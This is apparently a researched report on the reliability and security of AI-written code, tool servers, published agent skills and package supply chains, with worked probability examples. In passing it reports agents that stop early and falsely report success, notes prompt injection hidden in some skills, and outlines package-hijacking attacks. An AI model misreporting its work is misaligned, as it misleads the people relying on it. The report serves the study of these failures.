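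To tell whether AI-written code has more defects than human code, researchers need comparable samples of both, not just case histories. Such samples are rare. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares the two in Python, Java and C, notes that most security studies test AI code without testing human code for the same job.

For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the largest matched sample so far. They searched GitHub for comments, up to the end of 2025, in which developers say that a tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini produced the code, and then identified the function or file each comment referred to. In a manual check, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were labelled correctly.

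Each AI sample was paired with up to two pieces of human code of similar length from the same repository and in the same language. The human code predated the first sign of AI in that project. This left 36,855 AI-written functions and similar units, and 7,471 whole files.

The AI code did slightly better on security. CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of mistakes, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. Much of that gap came from unused variables and code that never runs, which are harmless and made up 45% of the AI alerts and 51% of the human ones. Without them, the rates are about 5.6 and 6.6. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.52.

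AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, but fewer in C++, Java and Python. It also had relatively more error-handling problems. The two had nearly the same structure, but 14% of AI lines duplicated code elsewhere, compared with 28% of human lines.

The AI code needed about the same attention in the first week after a commit, but over 90 days developers changed it more often and were slightly more likely to follow it with a fix. A minority of commits accounted for most of the extra work.

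These results contradict several laboratory studies that found AI code less secure. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers select and correct a model's output before committing it, a step that laboratory tests skip. If so, the results may not extend to packages that an agent writes and publishes with little supervision. The sample also consists of code whose authors admitted using AI, mostly ChatGPT, and doesn't identify the model versions, so it provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

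### Tool servers

A wrong tool description can mislead an agent even if the code has no bug. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tool descriptions with code across 2,214 servers offering 19,200 tools. About 11% of the tools had no description. Of the 17,030 with a description, 1,907 behaved differently from it, and 35% of servers had at least one such tool.

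Shi and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each tool's description matched its code. Their program collected the code that would run and asked the model two questions: whether the description matched the code, and whether it could find a mismatch. If the answers disagreed, the program used a third prompt to decide. The researchers tested this on 400 real tools for which they knew the correct answer. Asking only the first question found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only the second found all of them but raised many false alarms. The full procedure found 97% and wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 tools whose descriptions matched their code.

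Because most tools are sound, even that small error rate can produce many false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged the same proportion of sound tools in the large survey, about a third of the 1,907 findings are wrong, and the true rate is closer to 8% of described tools than 11%.

The most common fault, in 35% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. In about a quarter of cases, the description left out side effects. One tool was described as converting a PDF on the user's own machine but uploaded it to an outside service. Another was described as a weather forecast tool but looked up exchange rates. Just 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the faulty tools.

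*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies problems that developers reported. In 19 of them, a tool existed in the server's code but the server did not register it or present it properly to agents. In seven others, the tool and the server used different field names or data formats. These faults are less dangerous than a false description because they usually make the tool unavailable or cause the call to fail.

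Shi and colleagues did not measure how many of the servers AI wrote. They point to ordinary causes such as outdated documentation and features that were planned but never built. Models may well have written many of these servers and their descriptions, but that is an assumption.

### Published skills

The same caution applies to skills. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanners, examined 3,984 skills from the public collections ClawHub and skills.sh. It reported a critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%) and a problem of some kind in 36.8%. Reviewers confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, and eight of those were still available when Snyk published.

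The count of 76 malicious skills, about 1.9% of the collection, is the most reliable of these figures. The true number may be higher, because people reviewed only several hundred skills. The count may also overstate the variety of malicious skills, since Snyk counts a skill again if someone republishes it under a new name. One user had posted more than 40 skills with the same pattern.

The 13.4% figure depends on the accuracy of Snyk's scanner. The company reports no false critical alarms on the 100 most popular skills from skills.sh, but popular skills are probably better written than the rest. The 36.8% figure is even less informative because it includes skills that merely fetch web pages, which is often their purpose. Snyk's headline presents that figure as "Prompt Injection in 36%", but its scanner found prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent) in only 2.6% of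 ClawHub's skills.

Snyk did not investigate who wrote the skills, but models probably wrote many of them, because new submissions rose from under 50 a day to over 500 in a few weeks and the user with 40 similar skills was apparently generating them automatically. The scan is from February 2026, and ClawHub has since grown to more than ten times the size of Snyk's whole sample.

### Faults that raise no error

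For an agent that uses someone else's code, the worst faults are the ones that produce no error message.

The first kind is code whose behavior doesn't match its name or description. Shi and colleagues found a tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order, but the code sent the order immediately. An agent relying on that description might reasonably skip its own confirmation step, and the order would go through with no sign of a problem.

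Some libraries written by models also swallow errors, meaning that they detect a failure and carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. When vinext failed to shrink an image, it sent the original file without applying the site's login check. An early version of chardet 7 accepted damaged model data and used whatever part of it was readable. In both cases the caller got a result that looked normal. Mao and colleagues' findings suggest that AI code may be especially prone to this problem. Alerts for code that detects an error and does nothing about it were among the types that made up a larger share of alerts in AI code than in human code.

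Interfaces can also change without notice. After its repair in March, chardet still returned some encodings under new names, such as `cp1250` for Windows-1250, until August. Python can decode text with either name, so most programs were unaffected. But a program that compares the result with "Windows-1250" takes the wrong branch without raising an error. An agent that learned chardet from its training data would write that comparison, because it was correct for years.

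chardet has handled a later change better. Since March its changelog has warned that one default setting will be different in version 8.0, which gives users time to choose the setting they want. That helps an agent only if it reads the changelog, or if someone has limited the project to version 7.

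## How errors add up along a chain

A finished program depends on many artifacts: the packages the agent chose, the packages those need, the documentation it read and the instructions it followed. Even if each is usually sound, there can still be a good chance that at least one is faulty.

### The simplest case

Suppose a program relies on n artifacts. Each has a fault with probability f, and a check catches any given fault with probability c. An artifact harms the program only if it has a fault and the check misses it, which happens with probability f(1 − c). If faults are independent, so that a fault in one artifact makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the program ends up clean is

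(1 − f(1 − c))ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a fault rate of 4%.

| Faults caught | 5 artifacts | 20 artifacts | 100 artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 82% | 44% | 2% |
| Half (c = 0.5) | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| Nine in ten (c = 0.9) | 98% | 92% | 67% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured a single fault rate across packages, documentation and skills, and any such rate would depend on what counts as a fault. The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. Catching nine in ten faults has the same effect as cutting the fault rate from 4% to 0.4%, and an agent has more control over its own checks than over the quality of others' work.

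The formula isn't specific to AI. Mao and colleagues found nearly equal rates of high-risk alerts in AI-written and human-written code, so errors may compound in much the same way along a chain of human-written packages. The bigger worry with AI is the formula's assumption that errors are independent, because one model, or several similar ones, may write, document and review the code.

### Checkers that miss the same faults

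Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability q². Otherwise the covariance of the two misses has to be added. This equals their correlation r times the product of their standard deviations, and each standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The joint miss rate is therefore

q² + rq(1 − q)

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, two independent reviewers together miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%, and at a correlation of 1 they miss 20%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. In the example with 20 artifacts and a 4% fault rate, the program has an 85% chance of having no faults after one reviewer checks the artifacts. A second reviewer raises that to 97% if independent, but only to 91% at a correlation of 0.5.

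People make correlated mistakes too. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million more inputs.

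The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

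Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. If these programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and 121 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the 121 pairs combined programs from different harnesses. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

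Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that improvement came from one bad program, which produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures and could be outvoted by two better programs. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and nearly a third of the possible trios still failed on some inputs.

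Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models, many of them small or fairly old, write programs for 224 contest problems. They compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would give. Groups of three programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of that theoretical gain, and groups of three from a single model achieved 27%. Groups of five did no better. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which a quick check is also most likely to leave out.

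Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a better model isn't automatically a better independent checker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less often than the best single model at 90.5%.

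Using a different model as the reviewer is probably worthwhile, but the direct evidence is weak. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently generated. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model was no better than the original reviewing its own work. The records for the same-model reviews are incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

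### Tests that accept the bug

The correlation can be nearly complete when a model infers what a program should do from the program's code. If the model takes a test's expected result from faulty code, that code will pass the test.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model was worse at recognising a correct expected result when the code beside it contained a bug. In one case, the model rejected the correct value because the buggy method returned a different one.

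Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens in real projects. They took 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and introduced faults by making small changes to the code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code, had it write a test for the lines that the pull request had changed, and ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct code.

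Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The rest gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function crashed, and the generated test passed only if the call crashed.

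Common test generators would worsen this ratio because they keep only tests that pass on the existing code. They therefore discard every test that reveals a fault and keep tests that require the faulty behavior.

At the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed, between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests would still fail if someone corrected the fault they enforced. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty lines for unrelated reasons. A developer or agent who sees such a test fail may conclude that the correction broke something, and an agent told to keep all tests passing might even put the fault back.

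The faults in this study were artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents. The mechanism doesn't depend on model size, though, because if the code is the only description of what the program should do, a stronger model has no better source for the right answer.

Giving the tester a source other than the code should therefore help. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results from a plain-language requirement without seeing the code. These expected results agreed more with the requirement than with the program's actual behaviour. The study covers only ten bugs in one Java library, but it suggests that having the model write tests before it sees the code is an easy way to make them more independent.

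### What sharing does

When many programs use the same component, correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but makes the actual number vary more. Suppose 100 programs each depend on a separate component that has a 4% chance of failing, independently of the others. The expected number of failures is 4, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.0. If all 100 instead depend on one component with the same 4% chance, the expected number is still 4, but either every program fails or none does, and the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 19.6.

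Sharing a component therefore doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes the bad outcomes far worse. When components are separate, at least one failure almost always occurs, but practically never more than a dozen. A shared component usually causes no failures, but 4% of the time it causes 100.

Correlated faults can make an individual user's program more reliable. If a program relies on 20 artifacts, each with a 4% chance of being faulty, it will be free of faults 44% of the time when the faults are independent, but 96% of the time when the artifacts are either all sound or all faulty. It is still reasonable to worry about every model choosing the same libraries, because one fault could then affect everyone at once, but that is a separate problem from the reliability of one program.

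Sharing also has a practical advantage, because many users may notice a fault in a popular component and one release can fix it for all of them. That helps only if somebody notices in time. Attackers also benefit when many users rely on the same component, as with the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

### Agents that extend their own code

The formula treats artifacts as separate, but agents also build directly on earlier work, so a mistake in one step becomes part of the starting point for the next.

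Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend its own earlier code without seeing the tests. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other languages and pattern matching, so an agent that ties its first version closely to Python makes the later additions harder.

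None of the 15 models finished a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The tests from earlier checkpoints still apply at later ones, so one early mistake can make a model fail every checkpoint after it. Without those earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

The code also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measured the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-led repositories. Telling agents to avoid bloated code made the first version cleaner, but the code generally kept deteriorating at about the same rate.

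Newer models still have trouble with long sequences. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) sets 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with a time limit of two to four hours per step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. An attempt succeeds only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 18.5%, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model.

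Low scores like these don't prove that earlier mistakes make later steps harder. The tasks average 8.3 steps, so an agent with an independent 82% chance of passing each step would also finish about 18.5% of the tasks. The same problem affects EvoClaw, a benchmark of continuous development. *Agentic Software* (2026) reports that scores on it fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38%. Isolating the effect of inherited code requires testing agents on the same later task with different starting code.

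Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested coding agents on 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python repositories. For the second and third changes, each agent attempted the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Across 1,996 such pairs, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass.

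Most of the damage came from failures already present in the code an agent started from. When agents started from their own earlier code, it failed at least one earlier test two-thirds of the time, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on that failing code ended with all tests passing. In one example, an agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own, because it reused its faulty method of splitting the input into lines.

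The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already done by accident. In these cases, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. So the disadvantage seems to come much more from wrong behaviour than from ugly code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports supporting evidence from four benchmarks and four models. Building on agent code more often lowered later success, and the clearest sign in the code was a subtle change in behaviour. Standard measures of maintainability explained little.

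Orlanski and colleagues' findings are still relevant, because Pan and colleagues' sequences have only three changes and half of the repositories have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python. Untidy code could well cause problems over dozens of changes to a large program, but none of these experiments shows that it does.

A bad pattern can also spread without failing any test, because agents copy what they find. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) describes 5,625 trials with four agents, in which the new task called for one approach and the existing code used another. By default, the agents followed the existing code, but a written rule usually changed that. In tests on open-source repositories, the success rate rose from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120 when the harness automatically loaded a rule. Although Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files may do little for success on ordinary tasks, a short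 rule can stop an agent from repeating an old mistake.

### Errors that reveal themselves

A good objection to this arithmetic is that agents don't carry every error forward. Many errors produce an error message and the agent fixes them, as Claude Code eventually did in all of Vangala and Malik's Java projects.

Progress on long tasks also suggests that a fixed error rate per step is a poor predictor of what agents can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If a model completed half of all one-hour tasks and made fatal errors at a constant rate, it would complete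 a quarter of two-hour tasks and fewer than one in a hundred million 27-hour tasks. Agents must now be making far fewer errors per hour of work or repairing far more of them, though METR's figures don't separate the two.

The reply works for errors that get detected. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. In real work, the answer may be hard to check, and the agent may not know that it has failed. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

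Suppose again that 4% of artifacts have a fault, but three-quarters of the faults raise an error and agents repair 99% of those. The other quarter are silent, and checks catch only 10% of them. The formula then gives a program with 20 artifacts about an 83% chance of being clean. If agents repaired every fault that raises an error, the chance would still be about 83%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from silent faults. Catching half of the silent faults instead of 10% would raise it to about 90%.

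Better error repair therefore does little about a tool that acts differently from its description, a library that hides its own failures, a package that steals credentials while otherwise working normally, a test that contains the same bug as the code it checks, or an invented package name that an attacker has registered.

### Feedback over time

Besides staying within a program or spreading between programs, errors might also get into later models. A model invents a name or function, people and agents publish text that contains it, companies collect that text as training data, and the next model repeats the mistake with more confidence.

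Parts of this loop have happened. The invented command `npx react-codeshift` spread to 237 repositories through copied skills. In another case, a model's false claim led a company to change its product.

Soundslice is a website that turns pictures of sheet music into interactive notation. In 2025 its co-founder, Adrian Holovaty, noticed in the error logs that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written with ordinary keyboard characters. Holovaty told the news site 404 Media that people uploaded around 5 to 10 of these images a day for a month or two, according to PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*.

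ChatGPT had been telling people that Soundslice supported this format, which it never had. According to Holovaty's *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, the company chose between putting up disclaimers and building the feature. It built an importer, which had been near the bottom of its list of plans, and changed the site's text to mention it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* calls this possibly the first case of its kind. Holovaty was glad to add something useful but, according to the copy of the post in the AI Incident Database, also felt that the company had been forced into it.

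The false claim became true, so later models that repeat it will be right. This turned out fairly well because a person looked at the logs and understood the cause. Library maintainers could likewise add a missing function that models keep calling. That would be riskier if the function's name suggests a guarantee, such as making user input safe, because code written before the function existed might already rely on a stronger guarantee than the maintainer's version provides.

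The last part of the loop, through training data, is still conjecture. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of an invented name entering a training set and becoming more common in the next model's answers. The shared names Churilov found are consistent with models learning the same mistakes from the same public text, but Churilov doesn't trace any name to a particular text, let alone one that a model wrote. Companies filter training data and train models on whether code runs, and either practice could break the loop.

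The react-codeshift case would allow a reasonable test. The name entered public repositories in a commit on October 17, 2025, so researchers could ask models trained on data from before and after that date to modernise the same React code, and count how often each suggests react-codeshift. They would need to account for Eriksen's empty placeholder package, which has existed under that name since January 2026. So far, the best models appear to invent package names about as often in 2026 as in 2024. That gives no sign of a strong feedback effect, although better training could be hiding a weak one.

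## How much to trust a package before inspecting it

An agent can't read all the packages it installs, let alone their dependencies. Before opening any code, it needs a rough idea of how likely a package is to be bad. The registry provides some evidence, such as the package's age and the account that published it.

### From a base rate to a probability

Bayes' rule combines this evidence with a prior, the probability of a claim before anyone weighs the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 4 means a probability of 1 in 5:

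odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. Evidence that is equally common either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change how likely the claim is.

Suppose a model names a package from memory and the registry has a package by that name. The model may have invented the name, and somebody may have registered it since. In Churilov's study, roughly 4% of package mentions were inventions, and about 1% of the invented names had a package six months later. At those rates, out of 10,000 mentions, 9,600 would name real packages and 400 would use invented names, 4 of which would now lead to a package. The prior odds that the model invented the name are therefore 4 to 9,600, or about 1 to 2,400.

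The agent then finds that the package is new, has one release and lists no author. Suppose this profile is 200 times as common among registered inventions as among the other packages that models name, for example 60% against 0.3%. The odds that the package is a registered invention rise to 200 to 2,400, or 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%. Even a package this suspicious is probably not a registered invention, because registered inventions are so rare.

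Nobody has measured the ratio, assumed here to be 200, and the probability depends heavily on it. The table shows the probability for other ratios and registration rates.

| Invented names later registered | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 200 | Ratio of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 8% | 45% | 89% |

The ratio also depends on the comparison group. New packages with a single release are common on PyPI as a whole, but they should be rare among the packages a model names from memory, because the model learned those names from text written before its training ended. A ratio based on a random sample of PyPI would therefore be too low for packages named this way.

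The 1% is weak for a different reason. It is the share of invented names that have a package, but the calculation requires the share of invented mentions that lead to one. That share could be much higher than 1% if attackers register the names that models invent most often. It could also be lower, since only one of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented had a package by November, and those 104 names account for about 42% of the invented mentions.

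A package registered under an invented name isn't necessarily malicious. Of the 25 registered names, one is known to have carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others. If packages with the suspicious profile follow the same pattern, an 8% chance that a package has an invented name that someone registered means a 0.3% to 7% chance that it contains malware. This calculation leaves out all the other ways a package can be harmful, such as an attacker taking over a real project.

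Small probabilities still matter when agents install a lot of software. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, according to estimates by the company Bloom Security reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). At 4 in 10,000, a developer's machine would receive a registered invention about every seven months. This estimate is probably too high, because many installs repeat packages that a project already uses. But even a tenth of that rate would mean more than a dozen such installs a month across 1,000 developers.

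### A detector that reports probabilities

Most tools that look for invented packages give a yes-or-no answer. Hillah and colleagues built one that gives a probability, so users can set, for example, one threshold for asking a person to look and another for blocking an install.

The detector has six rules, and each starts with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Starting a rule at Beta(98, 2) is like assuming it has already given 98 correct warnings and 2 false alarms. The mean is 98 / (98 + 2), or 0.98, and the total of 100 determines how much new evidence it takes to move that mean.

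| Rule | Prior | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI has no package by this name | Beta(98, 2) | 0.98 |
| The same, and a real name is one character away | Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 |
| The lookup failed | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| Package is under 180 days old, with one release | Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 |
| Package is under 180 days old, with no author | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 |
| Package is under 180 days old, with an empty or one-word summary | Beta(2.5, 7.5) | 0.25 |

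The first three rules make up the registry channel, which checks whether the name exists. The other three make up the metadata channel, which covers invented names that a simple lookup can't catch because someone has already registered them.

Hillah and colleagues sort priors into three classes by the evidence behind them. Priors in the first class come from a published measurement of how often the rule is right, and carry the weight of that study's sample. Those in the second rest on an argument about how the check works, and can count for at most 100 observations. For example, if PyPI's server reports that a name doesn't exist, the report is almost certainly correct. Those in the third rest on engineering judgement and can count for at most 10 observations, so that real results soon outweigh them. The registry rules are all in the second class and the metadata rules all in the third, so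 none of the six has a measured prior.

The limits make a large difference once review results come in. If a person reviews a package with no author and finds it legitimate, Beta(3, 7) becomes Beta(3, 8) and the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.27. After 20 such false alarms, it would be 0.10. (The paper gives 0.13, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The same 20 false alarms would lower the first registry rule's probability only from 0.98 to 0.82.

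When several metadata rules apply to one package, the detector reports the highest of their probabilities instead of combining them. The rules all depend on the package being recent, so treating them as independent would count the same fact several times.

In tests on 1,734 generated programs, the metadata channel added ten warnings, all at 0.30. Six were about the package pyzenith and four about chartcraft. Both had appeared on PyPI within the previous six months with an empty author field. Hillah and colleagues don't accuse either package of wrongdoing, and both may well be legitimate young projects. pyzenith already had 18 releases. An empty author field is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Python's packaging standard puts the author's name in the email field when a developer supplies both a name and an email address.

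The test prompts supplied these names, so the ten warnings don't show that models had invented them. One prompt asked for code using "a niche library called pyzenith", and all six models complied.

The probabilities look well calibrated, which means that warnings given with 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time. The registry channel issued 225 warnings with about 97% confidence, and 95.6% were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points, or 2.9 with the metadata channel included. Hillah and colleagues also report the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities over all the programs, which penalises missed inventions as well as false alarms. It was about 0.022 with or without the metadata channel. A perfect score is 0, and a detector that never gave a warning would have scored 0.14.

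These results are less impressive than they look because the answer key was itself a PyPI lookup, so the test of the registry channel compares one lookup with another. The metadata warnings count as wrong by definition because both packages exist, so the test doesn't show whether 0.30 is a good estimate. Ten warnings about two packages are also only two independent cases, as the paper acknowledges.

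The worked example suggests that 0.30 is too high for a package that a model names from memory. Starting from odds of 1 to 2,400, an agent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach 0.30. A recent upload and an empty author field are unlikely to be that informative.

### What each clue costs to fake

A reassuring feature of a package remains useful evidence only if attackers find it hard to copy. Once harmful packages have it as often as harmless ones do, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it is no evidence of safety.

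An attacker can give a package a long history just by waiting. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who have published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. An attacker who doesn't want to wait can take over an old package that already has years of history.

An agent could learn more from a package's age by comparing it with the date its model's training data ends. If a model names a package from memory, but the package first appeared after that date, the model can't have learned the name from the package. It may have invented the name, or the name may have belonged to an earlier package whose owner deleted it. Both are reasons for suspicion. Both pyzenith and chartcraft would fail this test. An attacker can't backdate an upload, so to pass they would have to register the name before the training data ends or take over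 an older package. The comparison is useless when the name comes from a user, a README or a web search, and nobody seems to have measured how well it works.

A package's release history is easier to fake than its age. Uploads are free, and the group behind PromptMink published more than 300 versions of its packages in seven months. Regular releases over several years are better evidence, but mainly because they show that the package is old.

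Download counts are among the weakest clues, since anyone can write a script that downloads a package repeatedly, and scanners and mirrors also inflate the figures. The malicious packages in Arghire's report had 40,000 downloads between them. Attackers can also add malware after a package becomes popular. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Downloads can continue even after a registry blocks a package. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that unused-imports, a malicious package that npm had already blocked, still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026.

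The author's name on a package is free text, so anyone can enter any name. The account behind the package is harder to fake, especially if it has published well-known packages for years, but an attacker can try to steal it. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* explains that someone can buy the expired domain of a maintainer's email address and use it to take over the account. npm requires two-factor login for the maintainers of its top packages and plans to extend this to every package with over a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. Attackers can still deceive the maintainers. In *Adventures in Nodeland*, the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages describes a persistent contact who asked them to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted the developers of Lodash, dotenv and other widely used packages.

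A link to a source repository proves little by itself, because a publisher can enter the address of any popular project. The link becomes useful when an attestation connects the package to that repository, or when someone compares the published files with the source.

An attacker can also easily raise a package's number of dependents (other packages that require it) by publishing a dozen packages that all require the malicious one, much as PromptMink's bait packages did. Dependents from well-known, independent maintainers are much more convincing, because the attacker has to persuade each of those projects to add the package.

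These clues overlap, because a new package will usually have few releases, downloads and dependents. If each of three such clues has a ratio of 20, multiplying them gives 8,000, which would raise the probability in the worked example to 77%. But if all three only reflect that the package is new, the correct combined ratio is closer to 20 and the probability is below 1%.

A package's age, downloads, maintainers and dependents also describe the project rather than the particular release. When an attacker publishes a malicious version of a trusted package, as happened with litellm, that version inherits all of them. The release date is the only registry data that would look different.

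### What an attestation proves

An attestation is a signed statement of where a package came from. It usually includes the repository, the source code version and the automated build that produced the package. GitHub, which owns npm, describes this as "cryptographic proof of its source and build environment" (GitHub, 2025).

npm creates attestations automatically for packages published through Trusted Publishing. A maintainer tells npm which repository and build file may publish the package. When the build runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The maintainer no longer has to keep a long-lived password that someone could steal.

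An attestation that links a package file to the project's repository makes some attacks visible. If someone steals an old publishing token and uploads an altered file from their own computer, the file won't have that attestation. But an attestation doesn't show that the source code is correct, that anyone reviewed it, or that the person who started the build meant well. An attacker can put malware in a new repository, build it there and get a valid attestation for free.

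A malicious package is more convincing when the attacker publishes it from inside a real project. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), an analysis for the security company BoostSecurity, describes how a worm that steals credentials got into more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages on June 1, 2026. The attacker used a maintainer's account to add a fake release process to temporary branches (side copies of the code). npm's rule checked the name of the build file but accepted it from any branch, so the attacker didn't need to change the protected main branch. OpenSourceMalware reports that the affected packages averaged 80,000 downloads a week and that the campaign spread to more than 80 packages within days.

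The attestations on the Red Hat packages were accurate. They named the temporary branches, and checking those against the project's normal release branch would have exposed the attack, but nobody compared them. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised npm package, found in September, that also had valid provenance. Such cases are one reason people disagree about whether signatures or waiting periods protect users better, a debate covered in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

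### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security published details of a flaw that made some attestations unreliable even as evidence of origin. GitHub's identity tokens included both a repository's name and a number that stays the same if the owner renames the repository. But npm checked only the name until the repository had published its first version of the package, as Bloom researcher Golan Myers explains in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

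An attacker could exploit this if a maintainer had set up Trusted Publishing for a repository, never published from it, and later renamed, moved or deleted it, freeing the old name. The attacker could then create a repository under that name, add a build file with the expected filename, and publish new versions of the maintainer's package without stealing anything.

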